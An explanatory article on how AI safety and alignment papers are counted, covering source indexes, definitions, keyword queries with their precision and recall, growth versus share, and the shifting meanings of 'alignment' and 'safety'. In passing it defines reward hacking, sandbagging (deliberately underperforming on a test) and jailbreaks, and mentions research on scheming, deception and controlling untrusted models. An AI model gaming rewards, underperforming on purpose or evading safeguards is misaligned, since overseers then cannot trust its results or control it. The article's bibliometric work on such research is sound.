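# Counting AI Safety and Alignment Papers: Keyword Searches, Classifiers and Curated Lists

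## What it takes to count AI safety papers

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend and to act on the intended goals and values. Several groups have counted papers to try to measure how much of this research exists and how fast it is growing.

Counts of AI safety papers differ widely. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, found 9 AI safety papers among the 2,701 accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, an average of 7,500 a year. Both figures can be right because the two teams made different choices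 about which body of papers to search (the corpus), what to accept as AI safety (the definition), how to pick out the papers (the selection rule), and what to treat as one paper with one date (the unit).

### The corpus

Most counts draw on one or more of these sources.

| Source | What it holds | What it mostly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints: papers that authors post publicly before, or without, peer review | Papers whose authors never post them there |
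| Scopus | Records from journals, books and proceedings that the publisher Elsevier selects, for subscribers | Preprints, and venues that Elsevier has not selected |
| Web of Science | An older subscription index, also selective, with its strength in journals | Preprints and many conference papers |
| OpenAlex | A free index that gathers records automatically from many places | Less than the others, at the price of more errors in its records |
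| Conference proceedings | The papers that a conference accepted | Rejected papers, and usually workshop papers |

Blog posts and companies' internal reports are largely missing from all five. That matters more for AI safety than for most fields because much of the work appears only in such places, as *How much of ML research is about AI safety* acknowledges. Nobody knows how much work is unpublished. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the tool that produced the 45,000 figure, says military and commercial research may never become public.

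The choice of index can change a total considerably, even before anyone defines what counts as a safety paper. Elicit, a company that sells a literature-search tool, cites a 2025 review of 23 comparative studies in which OpenAlex returned up to twice as many records as Scopus and about 28% more than Web of Science. (Elicit searches OpenAlex, so it has some interest in the result.) Conference proceedings are much smaller than these indexes. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting and accepted 5,355. Some of the others will be on arXiv, so a count of proceedings would miss papers that a count of preprints would include.

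Two counts of the same conferences can start from different sets of papers. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected 23,135 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for 2000 to mid-2024. The LessWrong analysis has 22,661 from the same three conferences for 2019 to 2023 alone. Conference papers have no single index, so Li and colleagues took identifiers from DBLP, a computer-science bibliography, and looked up the rest in OpenAlex. They dropped workshop papers, short papers and posters. They also required each paper to have a DOI, a permanent identifier that many papers at these conferences lack. The DOI requirement probably explains most of the gap between the two counts.

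ETO instead combines arXiv, OpenAlex and three other sources into its Merged Academic Corpus. The corpus's *Documentation* puts its size at more than 280 million articles from all fields. The Almanac then keeps only articles with an English title or abstract, which removes a lot of Chinese work in particular. About half of the articles in the full corpus have no abstract in any language, so for many of them a classifier has little more than a title to use.

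### The definition

AI safety research has no official boundary. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that includes ETO, describes it in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* as research to identify, prevent and mitigate unintended behaviour in AI systems. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and organisations, calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through malfunction or malicious misuse. This definition adds misuse, which can occur when a model does exactly what its user intends, such as helping a criminal. The report's glossary defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms.

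Definitions this short cannot sort papers, so anyone counting them has to write a longer one. ETO found no authoritative AI safety journal and no safety category in the main repositories, and wrote its own rules with subject experts. Its definition, which it describes as deliberately broad, covers research that directly helps AI systems do their intended job, with few harmful side effects, under real-world conditions. It includes alignment, robustness (whether a system still works when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or hostile), explainability, unwanted bias, and testing in deployment. The definition applies to any type of AI system, so it treats both a credit-scoring model that discriminates and a self-driving car that kills someone as safety problems.

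A narrow definition limits the field to the alignment, oversight and misuse of highly capable systems, or to work that such systems motivate. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* uses a narrow definition and puts truthfulness, reliability and explainability, and ethics and fairness into separate classes outside safety. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, limit their scope to general-purpose AI and exclude self-driving cars.

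A 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich presents a test of how well image classifiers cope with photographs spoiled by noise, blur, snow and fog. It easily fits ETO's definition, because corrupted input data is on ETO's list of robustness topics. It would probably fail a narrow definition, because the systems are ordinary image classifiers and anyone who builds cameras or cars has reason to want better ones. A curator of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a hand-made list of research on the safety of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society as a whole), called Hendrycks's papers "very borderline" for similar reasons. The curator leaned towards leaving such work out in future, reasoning that it would exist even if nobody did research out of concern about transformative AI. This criterion concerns motive rather than quality, and motive is hard to judge from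 an abstract.

The broad field leaves out some work that the narrow one includes. ETO ordinarily excludes research agendas and studies of safety research itself, and its rules make public-policy papers less likely to qualify. The narrower LessWrong analysis has categories for policy and governance and for strategy and forecasting. The Singapore Consensus, as a list of research priorities, would fall outside ETO's definition of AI safety research. So subtracting the papers on bias and explainability is not enough to convert a broad count into a narrow one.

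People in the field also disagree about which definition is better. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that some people criticized and others praised the widening of the term beyond existential risk to include issues such as bias. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, narrowed their 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, whereas the 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

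A written definition still leaves room for judgement. When CSET researchers independently labelled 256 articles that ETO staff had already labelled under ETO's definition, the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time.

### The selection rule and its errors

A team can't carefully read every paper in a large corpus, so it needs a rule for selecting some. The rule may be a keyword query, a search for groups of papers that cite one another, a trained classifier, or a language model that reads titles and abstracts. Some curators instead compile a list by hand. Flagged papers are those that any of these methods marks as AI safety. These methods wrongly flag some papers and miss others that belong.

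Two fractions describe these errors:

- Precision = correctly flagged papers ÷ all flagged papers.
- Recall = correctly flagged papers ÷ all papers in the corpus that belong to the field.

The number of correctly flagged papers appears in both. It equals the flagged number times precision, and it also equals the true number times recall. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by recall gives a correction:

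**true number = flagged number × precision ÷ recall**

As an invented example, suppose a query flags 400 papers in a corpus of 10,000. Readers check them and find that 300 are AI safety papers, so precision is 75%. If recall is 60%, the true number is 400 × 0.75 ÷ 0.60 = 500. The query produced 100 false alarms and missed 200 real papers, so its raw total was 100 too low. If precision and recall had been equal, these errors would have cancelled out and the raw total would have been right, even though many of the flagged papers did not belong.

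Precision is fairly easy to estimate by reading a sample of flagged papers. Recall is much harder to estimate because the missed papers are scattered among all the papers the query didn't flag. In the example, 200 missed papers lie among 9,600 unflagged ones, about 2%, so a random sample of 100 unflagged papers would contain two on average. If the sample happens to contain one, estimated recall is 76% and the corrected total is about 400. If it contains four, estimated recall is 44% and the corrected total is nearly 700.

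Keeping the same selection rule does not remove its errors from a growth trend. Precision depends on how common safety papers are, so a figure from one year may be badly wrong for another. Suppose that some years earlier the same invented corpus also held 10,000 papers, but only 50 were about safety. The query still catches 60% of the safety papers, which is 30, and still wrongly flags about 1% of the rest, which is roughly 105. Its precision is now 22%, because only 30 of the 135 flagged papers are about safety. Someone who applied the later precision of 75% and corrected for the 60% catch rate would estimate 169 safety papers where there were 50. The raw counts of flagged papers would suggest that the field had tripled between the two dates, when it had grown tenfold.

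### The unit and the date

One piece of research can leave several records: a preprint, a workshop version, a conference paper, perhaps a journal article. Anyone counting papers has to decide whether these are one paper or several, and which year to give each paper. ETO merges the records it recognises as duplicates and, where its sources give different years, uses the earliest. A count of proceedings uses the year of the conference. A paper posted in late 2018 and presented in 2019 could therefore correctly count as a 2018 paper in ETO's data and a 2019 paper in the LessWrong analysis.

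### Counts, shares and growth

A field's share is its paper count divided by the total number of papers in the same corpus over the same period. The count and the share can give quite different impressions of the field, and published summaries often report the count's growth rate next to the share.

Growth percentages measure what has been added, so growth of 100% means a field has doubled, and growth of 300% means it has four times as many papers as before. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gave growth of 315% between 2017 and 2022, or a factor of 4.15. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) put the underlying yearly numbers at around 1,800 and over 7,000, which is consistent with that increase. Percentages from a small base deserve little weight. There were 9 conference papers in 2019, so nine more would have been growth of 100%.

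The number of safety papers can rise steeply while their share of the corpus stays flat, if the rest of the corpus grows just as fast. To use invented numbers again, 100 safety papers among 5,000 make up 2%, and so do 400 among 20,000. The new share equals the old share times the growth factor of safety papers, divided by the growth factor of all papers.

Safety's yearly share of AI research must have changed, even though ETO put it at about 2% for both 2017 to 2022 and 2018 to 2023. Each figure is a rounded average over six years, and the two periods have five years in common, so they could hardly differ much. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reported that AI research more than doubled between 2017 and 2022, while safety papers multiplied by about four. If "more than doubled" means a factor a little above two, safety's share roughly doubled over those years.

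Comparisons between countries also need to account for how much AI research each country produces. ETO's *AI safety* tables for 2019 to 2024 list 11,829 safety articles for the United States and 6,772 for China, but its matching table for all AI research lists 261,681 American articles and 459,932 Chinese ones. Safety therefore makes up about 4.5% of American AI articles and 1.5% of Chinese ones, a wider gap than the safety counts alone suggest. However, the safety share is growing faster in China. American safety articles grew by 66% while all American AI articles grew by 35%, which raised the share by about a quarter (1.66 ÷ 1.35 = 1.23). The Chinese figures were 365% and 119%, so the share roughly doubled (4.65 ÷ 2.19 = 2.12). These tables cover only articles with an English title or abstract, which probably affects the Chinese numbers most.

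## Keyword searches of arXiv and citation databases

A keyword query is the easiest selection rule to apply. It needs no training data, anyone with access to the same index can rerun it, and a reader who sees it can work out roughly what it will miss. Many counts of AI safety papers start with one, though some depend more on what people did with the results afterwards.

### How a query works

A bibliographic index stores each paper as a record with separate fields, such as title, abstract, author keywords, journal name and sometimes the reference list. Users choose which words to search for and which fields to search. A search of titles, abstracts and keywords finds papers that use a term prominently. In Scopus, a search of all fields also covers the references, so a paper on crop yields can match "artificial intelligence" because it cites an article from a journal with those words in its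 name.

Quotation marks restrict a search to an exact phrase, so "AI safety" does not match "the safety of AI systems". An asterisk is a wildcard for any ending, so safe* matches safe, safer, safety and safeguard. Among the Boolean operators that combine terms, OR adds papers to the results, while AND and NOT remove them. The query "machine learning" AND (safe* OR align*) would match a paper about training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests safely, but also papers about food safety or aligning DNA sequences, provided each mentions machine learning. It would miss a paper on deceptive chatbots whose abstract contains neither stem.

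Subject categories can narrow a search further. To count AI papers in the natural sciences, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) combined seven terms, including "neural network*", with the Web of Science categories for each discipline. On arXiv, authors choose a primary category, such as machine learning, and can cross-list the paper in others. Adding totals across categories counts cross-listed papers more than once. Counting each paper only under its primary category avoids this, but a search of the machine-learning category would then miss safety papers whose primary category is cryptography and security.

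Calculating the safety share also requires a total for all AI papers, which usually depends on a query too. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) collected 364 candidate terms from earlier studies, cut the list to 203, and found 5,193,154 AI-related papers in Scopus since 2000. The five most frequent terms account for about half of these papers. One of those terms, "image processing", appears in 579,306 papers. A researcher who doesn't regard image processing as AI could therefore get a total up to 11% smaller and a correspondingly larger safety share.

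### Narrow queries

In *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) made an early attempt to measure the field with search queries. They covered eleven areas: AI ethics, AI policy, robustness, explainability and interpretability, fairness, value alignment, reward hacking (earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend), interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system), safe exploration, distributional shift and privacy. They adjusted the queries on Scopus until about 90% of the papers they sampled from the results were relevant, then ran the final queries on Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar.

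The data date from 26 January 2020 and cover papers from 1985 to 2019. They show a significant increase in research since 2015, with explainability and interpretability contributing more to the growth than any other area. AI policy had hardly any papers before 2018.

"Purity" here means precision, and it doesn't measure recall. Suppose a query returns 100 papers and 90 are relevant. Purity is 90% whether the index holds 100 relevant papers or 2,000, but recall is 90% in the first case and 4.5% in the second.

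Several of the published queries probably have low recall. The one for value alignment required the word "ethics", which a technical paper on learning human preferences may never use. The one for distributional shift (a change in the data between training and use) required "artificial intelligence" written out in full, though many people who study the problem write "machine learning". Each additional required term tends to remove irrelevant results but also exclude more relevant papers. Juric and colleagues also dropped some topics, such as verifiability, because they couldn't find a query that returned few irrelevant papers, so papers on those topics were counted only if another query caught them.

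The papers they found have some slightly surprising keywords, including "decision trees" (1,017 times), "fuzzy systems" (929) and "genetic algorithms" (738). Fuzzy systems are sets of rules that work with degrees of truth, and engineers were using them decades before the term "AI safety" existed. Juric and colleagues suggest they are emerging as a complement to deep learning where it falls short.

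The query seems a more likely explanation. For interpretability, they searched all fields for "interpretable" or "interpretability" together with "artificial intelligence". Engineers have long recommended fuzzy rules and decision trees because people can read them, so papers on these methods could match the first term, and the second could come from a reference or a journal's name. The journals with the most technical papers in the results are consistent with this. *Expert Systems with Applications* is first with 249, and *Applied Soft Computing* is fifth with 154.

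Some of these papers probably count as explainability research under a broad definition, which may be how they passed the purity check. But explainability drove the reported growth, so part of the rise in "AI safety" may be ordinary applied work on interpretable classifiers. The paper lists query errors and the growing number of places to publish among its limitations, and says its authors did not read all the papers.

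*Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) used a much narrower search, looking for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in Scopus titles, abstracts and keywords. It analysed 608 documents from 1995 to 20 June 2025, of which 81.58% date from 2021 or later. The yearly count rose from 10 in 2017 to 45 in 2022 and 198 in 2024, and the first half of 2025 added 120.

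ETO counted about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023, while the yearly figures from Azmi and colleagues for the same period add up to 266. ETO's broad definition and larger corpus explain some of the gap. Much of the rest must come from searching for the phrase "AI safety", because a paper on adversarial attacks or reward hacking can belong to the field without using those words.

The search therefore measures how many authors use a label, and the growth partly reflects more authors adopting it. It also favours people who use the label often. The University of Louisville and Oxford tie as the most productive institutions, with 25 documents each. Roman Yampolskiy, who works at Louisville, is the most productive author, also with 25.

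Two details make the yearly figures harder to interpret. Not all of the 608 documents are research papers, since they include 15 conference reviews, eight notes, three editorials, a letter and an erratum. Azmi and colleagues also write that they selected the 608 "most cited" publications. This may only be loose wording for everything the search returned, but if they dropped papers with few citations, the counts for recent years are probably too low, because new papers have had little time to be cited.

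### Wide queries and human screening

The opposite approach is to search widely and have people throw out what doesn't belong. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, did this for a review of mostly peer-reviewed research. They searched titles, abstracts and author keywords in Web of Science and Scopus with a hierarchy of queries:

1. The first query collected AI papers, using terms such as "AI", "frontier AI", "machine learning" and "reinforcement learning".
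2. The second contained three stems: safe*, robust* and align*.
3. The third kept papers that matched both of the first two.
4. The fourth kept those that also contained a word connected with design, deployment, operation or decommissioning, such as "system", "model*", "data*", "train*" or "delet*".

The last step can't have removed much, because it is hard to write a machine-learning abstract without "model", "data" or "system". The three stems are also very broad, and "robust*" alone matches a great deal of ordinary work in statistics and engineering.

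After removing duplicates, the two authors had 2,666 papers from the databases. Such broad terms should match far more papers in indexes with millions of AI papers, so the search probably had some further limit. They added 117 papers by following citations from 11 influential papers (snowball sampling). They then screened titles and abstracts, read the full text of the remaining papers, and kept 383.

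People rejected 2,400 of the 2,783 candidates, or 86%. The query's own precision was at most 14%, assuming all 383 remaining papers came from the databases. It was 10% if every snowballed paper survived the screening.

The exclusion rules therefore shaped the total far more than the search terms did. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh rejected papers that did not focus mainly on AI, papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, and papers too tied to one application to offer wider lessons. The second and third rules leave a lot to judgement. An author could get a paper on noisy data counted by adding a sentence about safety to its introduction.

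The stems still affected the results. Noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data and corrupted inputs, were the most common type of risk in the 383 papers, and a search for "robust*" is good at finding this kind of work. The review concludes that AI safety research is broad and goes well beyond existential risk. That may well be true, but different stems would have given a different balance between topics.

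The paper acknowledges that a focus on peer-reviewed research "inherently excludes a significant portion of the AI safety landscape", since preprints on arXiv are often the first outlet for this work. Snowball sampling recovered some influential preprints, but the paper doesn't treat it as comprehensive. It also excludes online discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and soon became dated, since the Scopus figures from Azmi and colleagues show more than twice as many documents for 2024 as for 2023.

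Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's later review, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), made up for some of this without a new query. To the original 383 papers, it added 1,397 from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research. It used the same inclusion rules, and collection ended on 9 July 2025. The review compared the resulting 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers.

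These counts don't establish that the two fields are the same size. The ethics papers come only from the proceedings of two conferences since 2018, with 833 from AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and 937 from FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), so ethics research published elsewhere is missing. The safety total depends on which organisations the authors chose, and they acknowledge that this may have introduced selection bias. The increase from 383 to 1,780 doesn't measure growth either, because the second collection included preprints and laboratories' publications that the first had mostly excluded.

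### Keywords within a fixed set of conferences

Searching the same conferences every year makes it easier to compare years and to calculate the share of papers on a topic. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has the longest recent series of this kind, covering AAAI, AIES, FAccT, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS. Its count of papers on responsible AI, which includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety, rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025.

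The number of papers grew 19% in the last year. The largest of the four subtopics, security and safety, had 641 papers, up 23%. The subtopics add up to 1,756, more than the total, because one paper can count under several. The series seems stable between editions, at least for recent years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gave 992 papers for 2023 and 1,278 for 2024, and the new edition repeats both figures.

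At the four general conferences, responsible AI made up close to 8% of accepted papers in 2025. Stanford HAI describes this share as flat since 2019, so the rising count mostly reflects larger conferences. At AAAI, though, the share fell from about 13% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. In the same year, the number of papers from the United States halved from 788 to 394, while the number from China rose from 322 to 812. The report finds this consistent with China's lead in AI publishing generally, but the change is very large for one year, and a difference in how the team collected or assigned papers might explain part of it.

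The team first searches the conference papers for keywords. People then check matches on the most ambiguous words, such as "bias", and a language model checks the remaining matches using their titles and abstracts. These checks raise precision, but they can't recover papers that no keyword matched. The published keyword list for security includes "adversarial attack", "cybersecurity", "fraud detection", "red teaming" and "safety". It omits "alignment", "robustness" and "jailbreak", the usual word for a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.

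The report's own figures allow a rough test of recall. FAccT and AIES are conferences on the social and ethical side of AI, yet the method flagged only 67% of FAccT papers and 55% of AIES papers in 2025. If nearly everything presented there counts as responsible AI, the method misses between a third and a half of it. The true share may be smaller, because some papers cover labour, the environment or other topics outside the four subtopics.

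A longer keyword list matches far more papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. About 95% of FAccT papers and 96% of AIES papers from 2020 to 2025 matched at least one of them. The safety keywords include "corrigibility" and "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming on a test), but also common words such as "testing" and "validation".

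They also measured the keywords' recall, which is rare. They assembled 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated ones, and their safety keywords found 90.67% of the safety papers. That figure is probably too high, since they drew the safety papers from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords. The keywords also wrongly flagged 41.3% of the non-safety papers. That rate can't have held across the whole corpus of 102,329 papers, because it would have produced over 40,000 false positives, and only 11,831 papers matched any keyword. Perhaps the test counted ethics papers as false positives for safety, which would make it much harder than the real task.

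A language model then read each title and abstract as a second filter to remove false positives, cutting the 11,831 papers to 6,442. The results varied widely from place to place.

| Source | Papers | Matched a keyword | Remained after the model's check | Proportion of matches that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT | 890 | 843 | 814 | 97% |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 | 602 | 98% |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 53% |
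| ACL Anthology (language research) | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 | 35% |

If the model's decisions were right, the same keywords had a precision of 98% at ICLR and 35% in the ACL Anthology, so precision in one corpus is a poor guide to precision in another. The difference in precision between ICLR and NeurIPS is strange, though, because the two conferences publish similar work. The keywords also matched 13% of NeurIPS papers but only 6% of ICLR papers, so the team's data for the two may have differed.

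*Whose Safety?* (2026), which classifies papers as safety research, shows a much steeper rise than the AI Index. It reports 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted conference papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The AI Index has 168 papers on security and safety in 2020, about five times as many as *Whose Safety?*, and 641 in 2025, half as many.

The two projects do not cover the same conferences, but their keywords probably explain much of the difference in growth. Terms such as "adversarial attack" and "fraud detection" pick up older security research that a narrower definition would leave out. A list without "alignment" or "jailbreak" will miss some of the work that has grown fastest since 2023. Both errors make the number of papers in the AI Index's count appear to grow more slowly.

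### Searching arXiv

None of these projects relied on a plain keyword count of arXiv, even though papers appear there months before a conference or journal publishes them, everything is free to read, and anyone can download the records in bulk. Because arXiv has no safety category, a search has to combine keywords with the general computer-science categories.

arXiv's records lack citation counts and seldom give authors' institutions in a usable form, so they are a poor basis for comparing countries. Roytburg and Miller left arXiv out partly because preprints have not passed peer review and partly because authors often post a paper there while a conference is considering it, so it could be counted twice.

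arXiv's own growth is another difficulty. Contaldi (2026), who had an AI model carry out the analysis under his direction, found that monthly submissions have grown by about 9% a year for three decades. At that rate, a topic that keeps a constant share of arXiv gains 68% more papers in six years. The growth has not been steady, either. Submissions sped up in mid-2022 because of AI research within computer science, and again between December 2025 and February 2026, when the rise was largest in mathematics and did not appear in the AI categories. On arXiv, a share calculated within the same categories and months is therefore a better guide than a raw count.

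Reporting a share instead of a count will not fully correct for a change in what arXiv accepts. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer-science section would consider review articles (surveys of earlier work) and position papers only after they had passed peer review and a journal or conference had accepted them. Authors must supply proof of acceptance, and The Decoder reports that arXiv will probably reject submissions without it. The change does not affect ordinary research papers.

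Moderators used to accept reviews and position papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library. It quotes arXiv's explanation that language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write". arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, 404 Media reported, and other sections may adopt the same rule.

The rule could distort a count of AI safety papers. Some surveys and position papers will never reach arXiv, while others will arrive months later, after acceptance, and may be counted in a different year. Some will be posted elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, responded to the rule by inviting Stanford authors to post their preprints there.

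The rule's effect on safety's share depends on whether surveys and position papers make up a larger proportion of safety papers than of other computer science papers. They may well, since safety research produces many research agendas and arguments about risk, but nobody seems to have measured it. In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 papers are about safety, a share of 5%. Surveys and position papers make up 15% of the safety papers and 5% of the others. If the rule removes them all, 425 of the remaining 9,450 papers are about safety, and the share falls by a tenth, to 4.5%, without any change in what researchers work on.

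A researcher could avoid the break by also removing surveys and position papers from the earlier years. But arXiv has no field for article type, so identifying them would take another query or classifier, which would make its own errors.

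## How "alignment" and "safety" changed meaning, and what that does to keyword counts

A keyword query can stay the same for twenty years while authors change how they use the words in it. ETO's *New features*, a post about newer ways of finding papers, describes keyword search as brittle partly for this reason. Changes in usage are a particular problem for "alignment" and "safety", the two most obvious search terms for this field, because both are ordinary words that many other researchers also use.

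### "Alignment"

"Alignment" was a technical term long before anyone applied it to an AI system's goals. Biologists align DNA sequences to see which parts correspond. In machine translation, word alignment means matching the words in a sentence to the words in its translation. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) connects this older task to attention, a mechanism in neural translation systems that also captures some notion of alignment between words. Computer-vision researchers align two images of the same scene, or match images to captions. Papers on all these subjects can mention neural networks, so adding "machine learning" to a query does not remove them.

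*Alignment*, a 2025 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reports that Google Scholar returned about 1.22 million results for the word from 2010 to 2014, when hardly anyone wrote about AI alignment, and 967,000 from 2020 to 2024. These counts are very approximate, but they show no sign of the boom in AI alignment research.

The AI sense of "alignment" is fairly recent. According to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, a LessWrong discussion, Shapiro and Shachter wrote about "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper that attracted little notice. The phrase spread after November 2014, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell described "the value alignment problem" in a short essay. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) quotes his call for "intelligence that is provably aligned with human values".

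Also in 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, wrote a research agenda titled "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". According to another LessWrong thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined?*, it was MIRI's first paper to use the term. It is unclear who coined it. In the same thread, Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls that Russell suggested the word, while another contributor asked Russell, who denied coining it. Both accounts could be true. Sociologists had already used "alignment" in a sense close to the AI one. Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* cites a 1976 paper about the alignment between people's conduct and what their culture expects.

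The new term took several years to become standard. Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher, still preferred "AI control" in 2016. The Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, took its name in 2018, and Wikipedia's editors renamed "motivation control" to "alignment" in 2020. Russell moved on to "provably beneficial AI" and then "the control problem". A search for "AI alignment" in papers from the mid-2010s would therefore miss a lot of the work now called alignment.

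In about 2021, companies began to use "alignment" to mean something they could do to an existing language model. OpenAI's 2021 paper on its code-writing model, Codex, discussed whether the model was aligned with its users' intentions. In January 2022, OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions, as better aligned than its predecessor. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website and found 4 mentions of "alignment" in 2021 and 57 in 2022.

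The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A later method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the pairs without the second model. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) calls preference optimisation a dominant paradigm for aligning language models. The preferences need not concern anything dangerous. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026), a review of language research, found papers whose alignment targets were humour and verbosity.

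Some researchers now distinguish several kinds of alignment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) associates preference alignment with a model's tone, value alignment with its viewpoint, and safety alignment with resisting attacks and refusing malicious prompts. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey, widens the term to include robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality, and acknowledges that the boundaries are vague. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023) treats "alignment" as a word that needs a concrete meaning before anyone can measure it.

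Grietzer and Jha (2024), in *The problem with the word alignment*, list six problems that people call "the alignment problem":

- preventing AI agents from taking over;
- making AI systems' reasoning intelligible;
- getting systems to solve problems as specified;
- protecting human agency;
- teaching advanced agents what people value;
- making sure that AI has good long-term effects on society.

A paper on any of these could have "alignment" in its title, but a narrow definition of AI safety might include only some of them.

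Dönmez and Falenska's review shows how this lowers the precision of keyword searches. They searched 37,260 English abstracts from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language research. Their seven keywords included "alignment", "value", "feedback" and "preferences", and 1,089 abstracts matched at least two. They grouped these by topic and dropped groups clearly about something else, such as medical text or code generation, which left 790. Three annotators read the titles and abstracts and judged 497 to be about alignment.

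So 37% of the papers were false positives even after the automatic cleaning. If the discarded groups contained no alignment papers, the original query had a precision of 46%. Its precision would probably have been much lower in 2012, when "alignment" in this archive nearly always meant word alignment. A query's precision can rise over time if the meaning a researcher wants replaces an older one.

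### "Safety"

Engineers have long studied safety, so the word was never likely to identify one branch of AI research. In safe reinforcement learning, a long-standing line of work, a system learns by trial and error within limits, such as keeping a robot arm away from people. Research on self-driving cars raises similar problems. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces the term "AI safety" to separate discussions in the mid-2000s about how to keep a hypothetical AI with general abilities at or above human level from harming humanity.

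"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, brought these two lines of work closer together. It was about accidents in machine-learning systems, and its topics included harmful side effects, safe exploration, and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people can't check in full). Safe exploration was already a standard topic in reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues note that the paper treated security against malicious attackers as a separate but closely related field.

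By 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* also included malicious use in safety. In research on language models, "safety" now often means that a model refuses dangerous requests and resists jailbreaks. *Whose Safety?* found that abstracts on safety typically use words such as "harmful", "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak" to describe what goes wrong. Between 2020 and 2025, the research it counted shifted from understanding models towards attacking and constraining language models.

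"Safety" also refers to catastrophic risk, especially in public debate and AI companies' policies, but few conference papers study the most extreme risks directly. Of the 2,182 safety papers in *Whose Safety?*, only 28 were mainly about controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

OpenAI's website used "safe" and related words in several of these senses within a decade. Wilfley and colleagues counted 121 mentions in 2019, up from 30 in 2018. OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning, in 2019. Mentions fell to 24 in 2021, then reached 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024. By then, typical phrases included "safety risk" and "safety security committee". These word counts are not adjusted for how much OpenAI published, so they are better evidence of changing usage than of growing research.

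Researchers have proposed quite different definitions of "AI safety". Lin and colleagues would limit it to unintended harm and use "AI security" for defence against deliberate attacks, which would move most research on jailbreaks out of safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for including any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would bring in bias, misinformation and privacy. If authors widely adopted either definition, a search for "AI safety" would return a different set of papers even if the research itself stayed the same.

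### Three kinds of drift

When people start using a search term for something outside the field, the query returns more irrelevant papers and its precision falls. In reinforcement learning, for example, a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Wilfley and colleagues found 143 mentions of the word on OpenAI's website in 2017, mostly in phrases such as "policy gradient", then 10 in 2020 and 122 in 2024, when it more often referred to governance. It would be wrong to read these counts as a collapse and recovery of interest in AI policy.

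Researchers can also rename work without changing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote about "friendly AI" before switching to "alignment". A query with only the newer term misses the earlier work, so recall rises as the name catches on. A title search for the exact word "alignment" would also miss MIRI's 2014 agenda, which has "Aligning" in its title. A 2017 rewrite of the agenda replaced "Superintelligence" in the title with "Machine Intelligence", so a title search for "superintelligence" would find only the first version.

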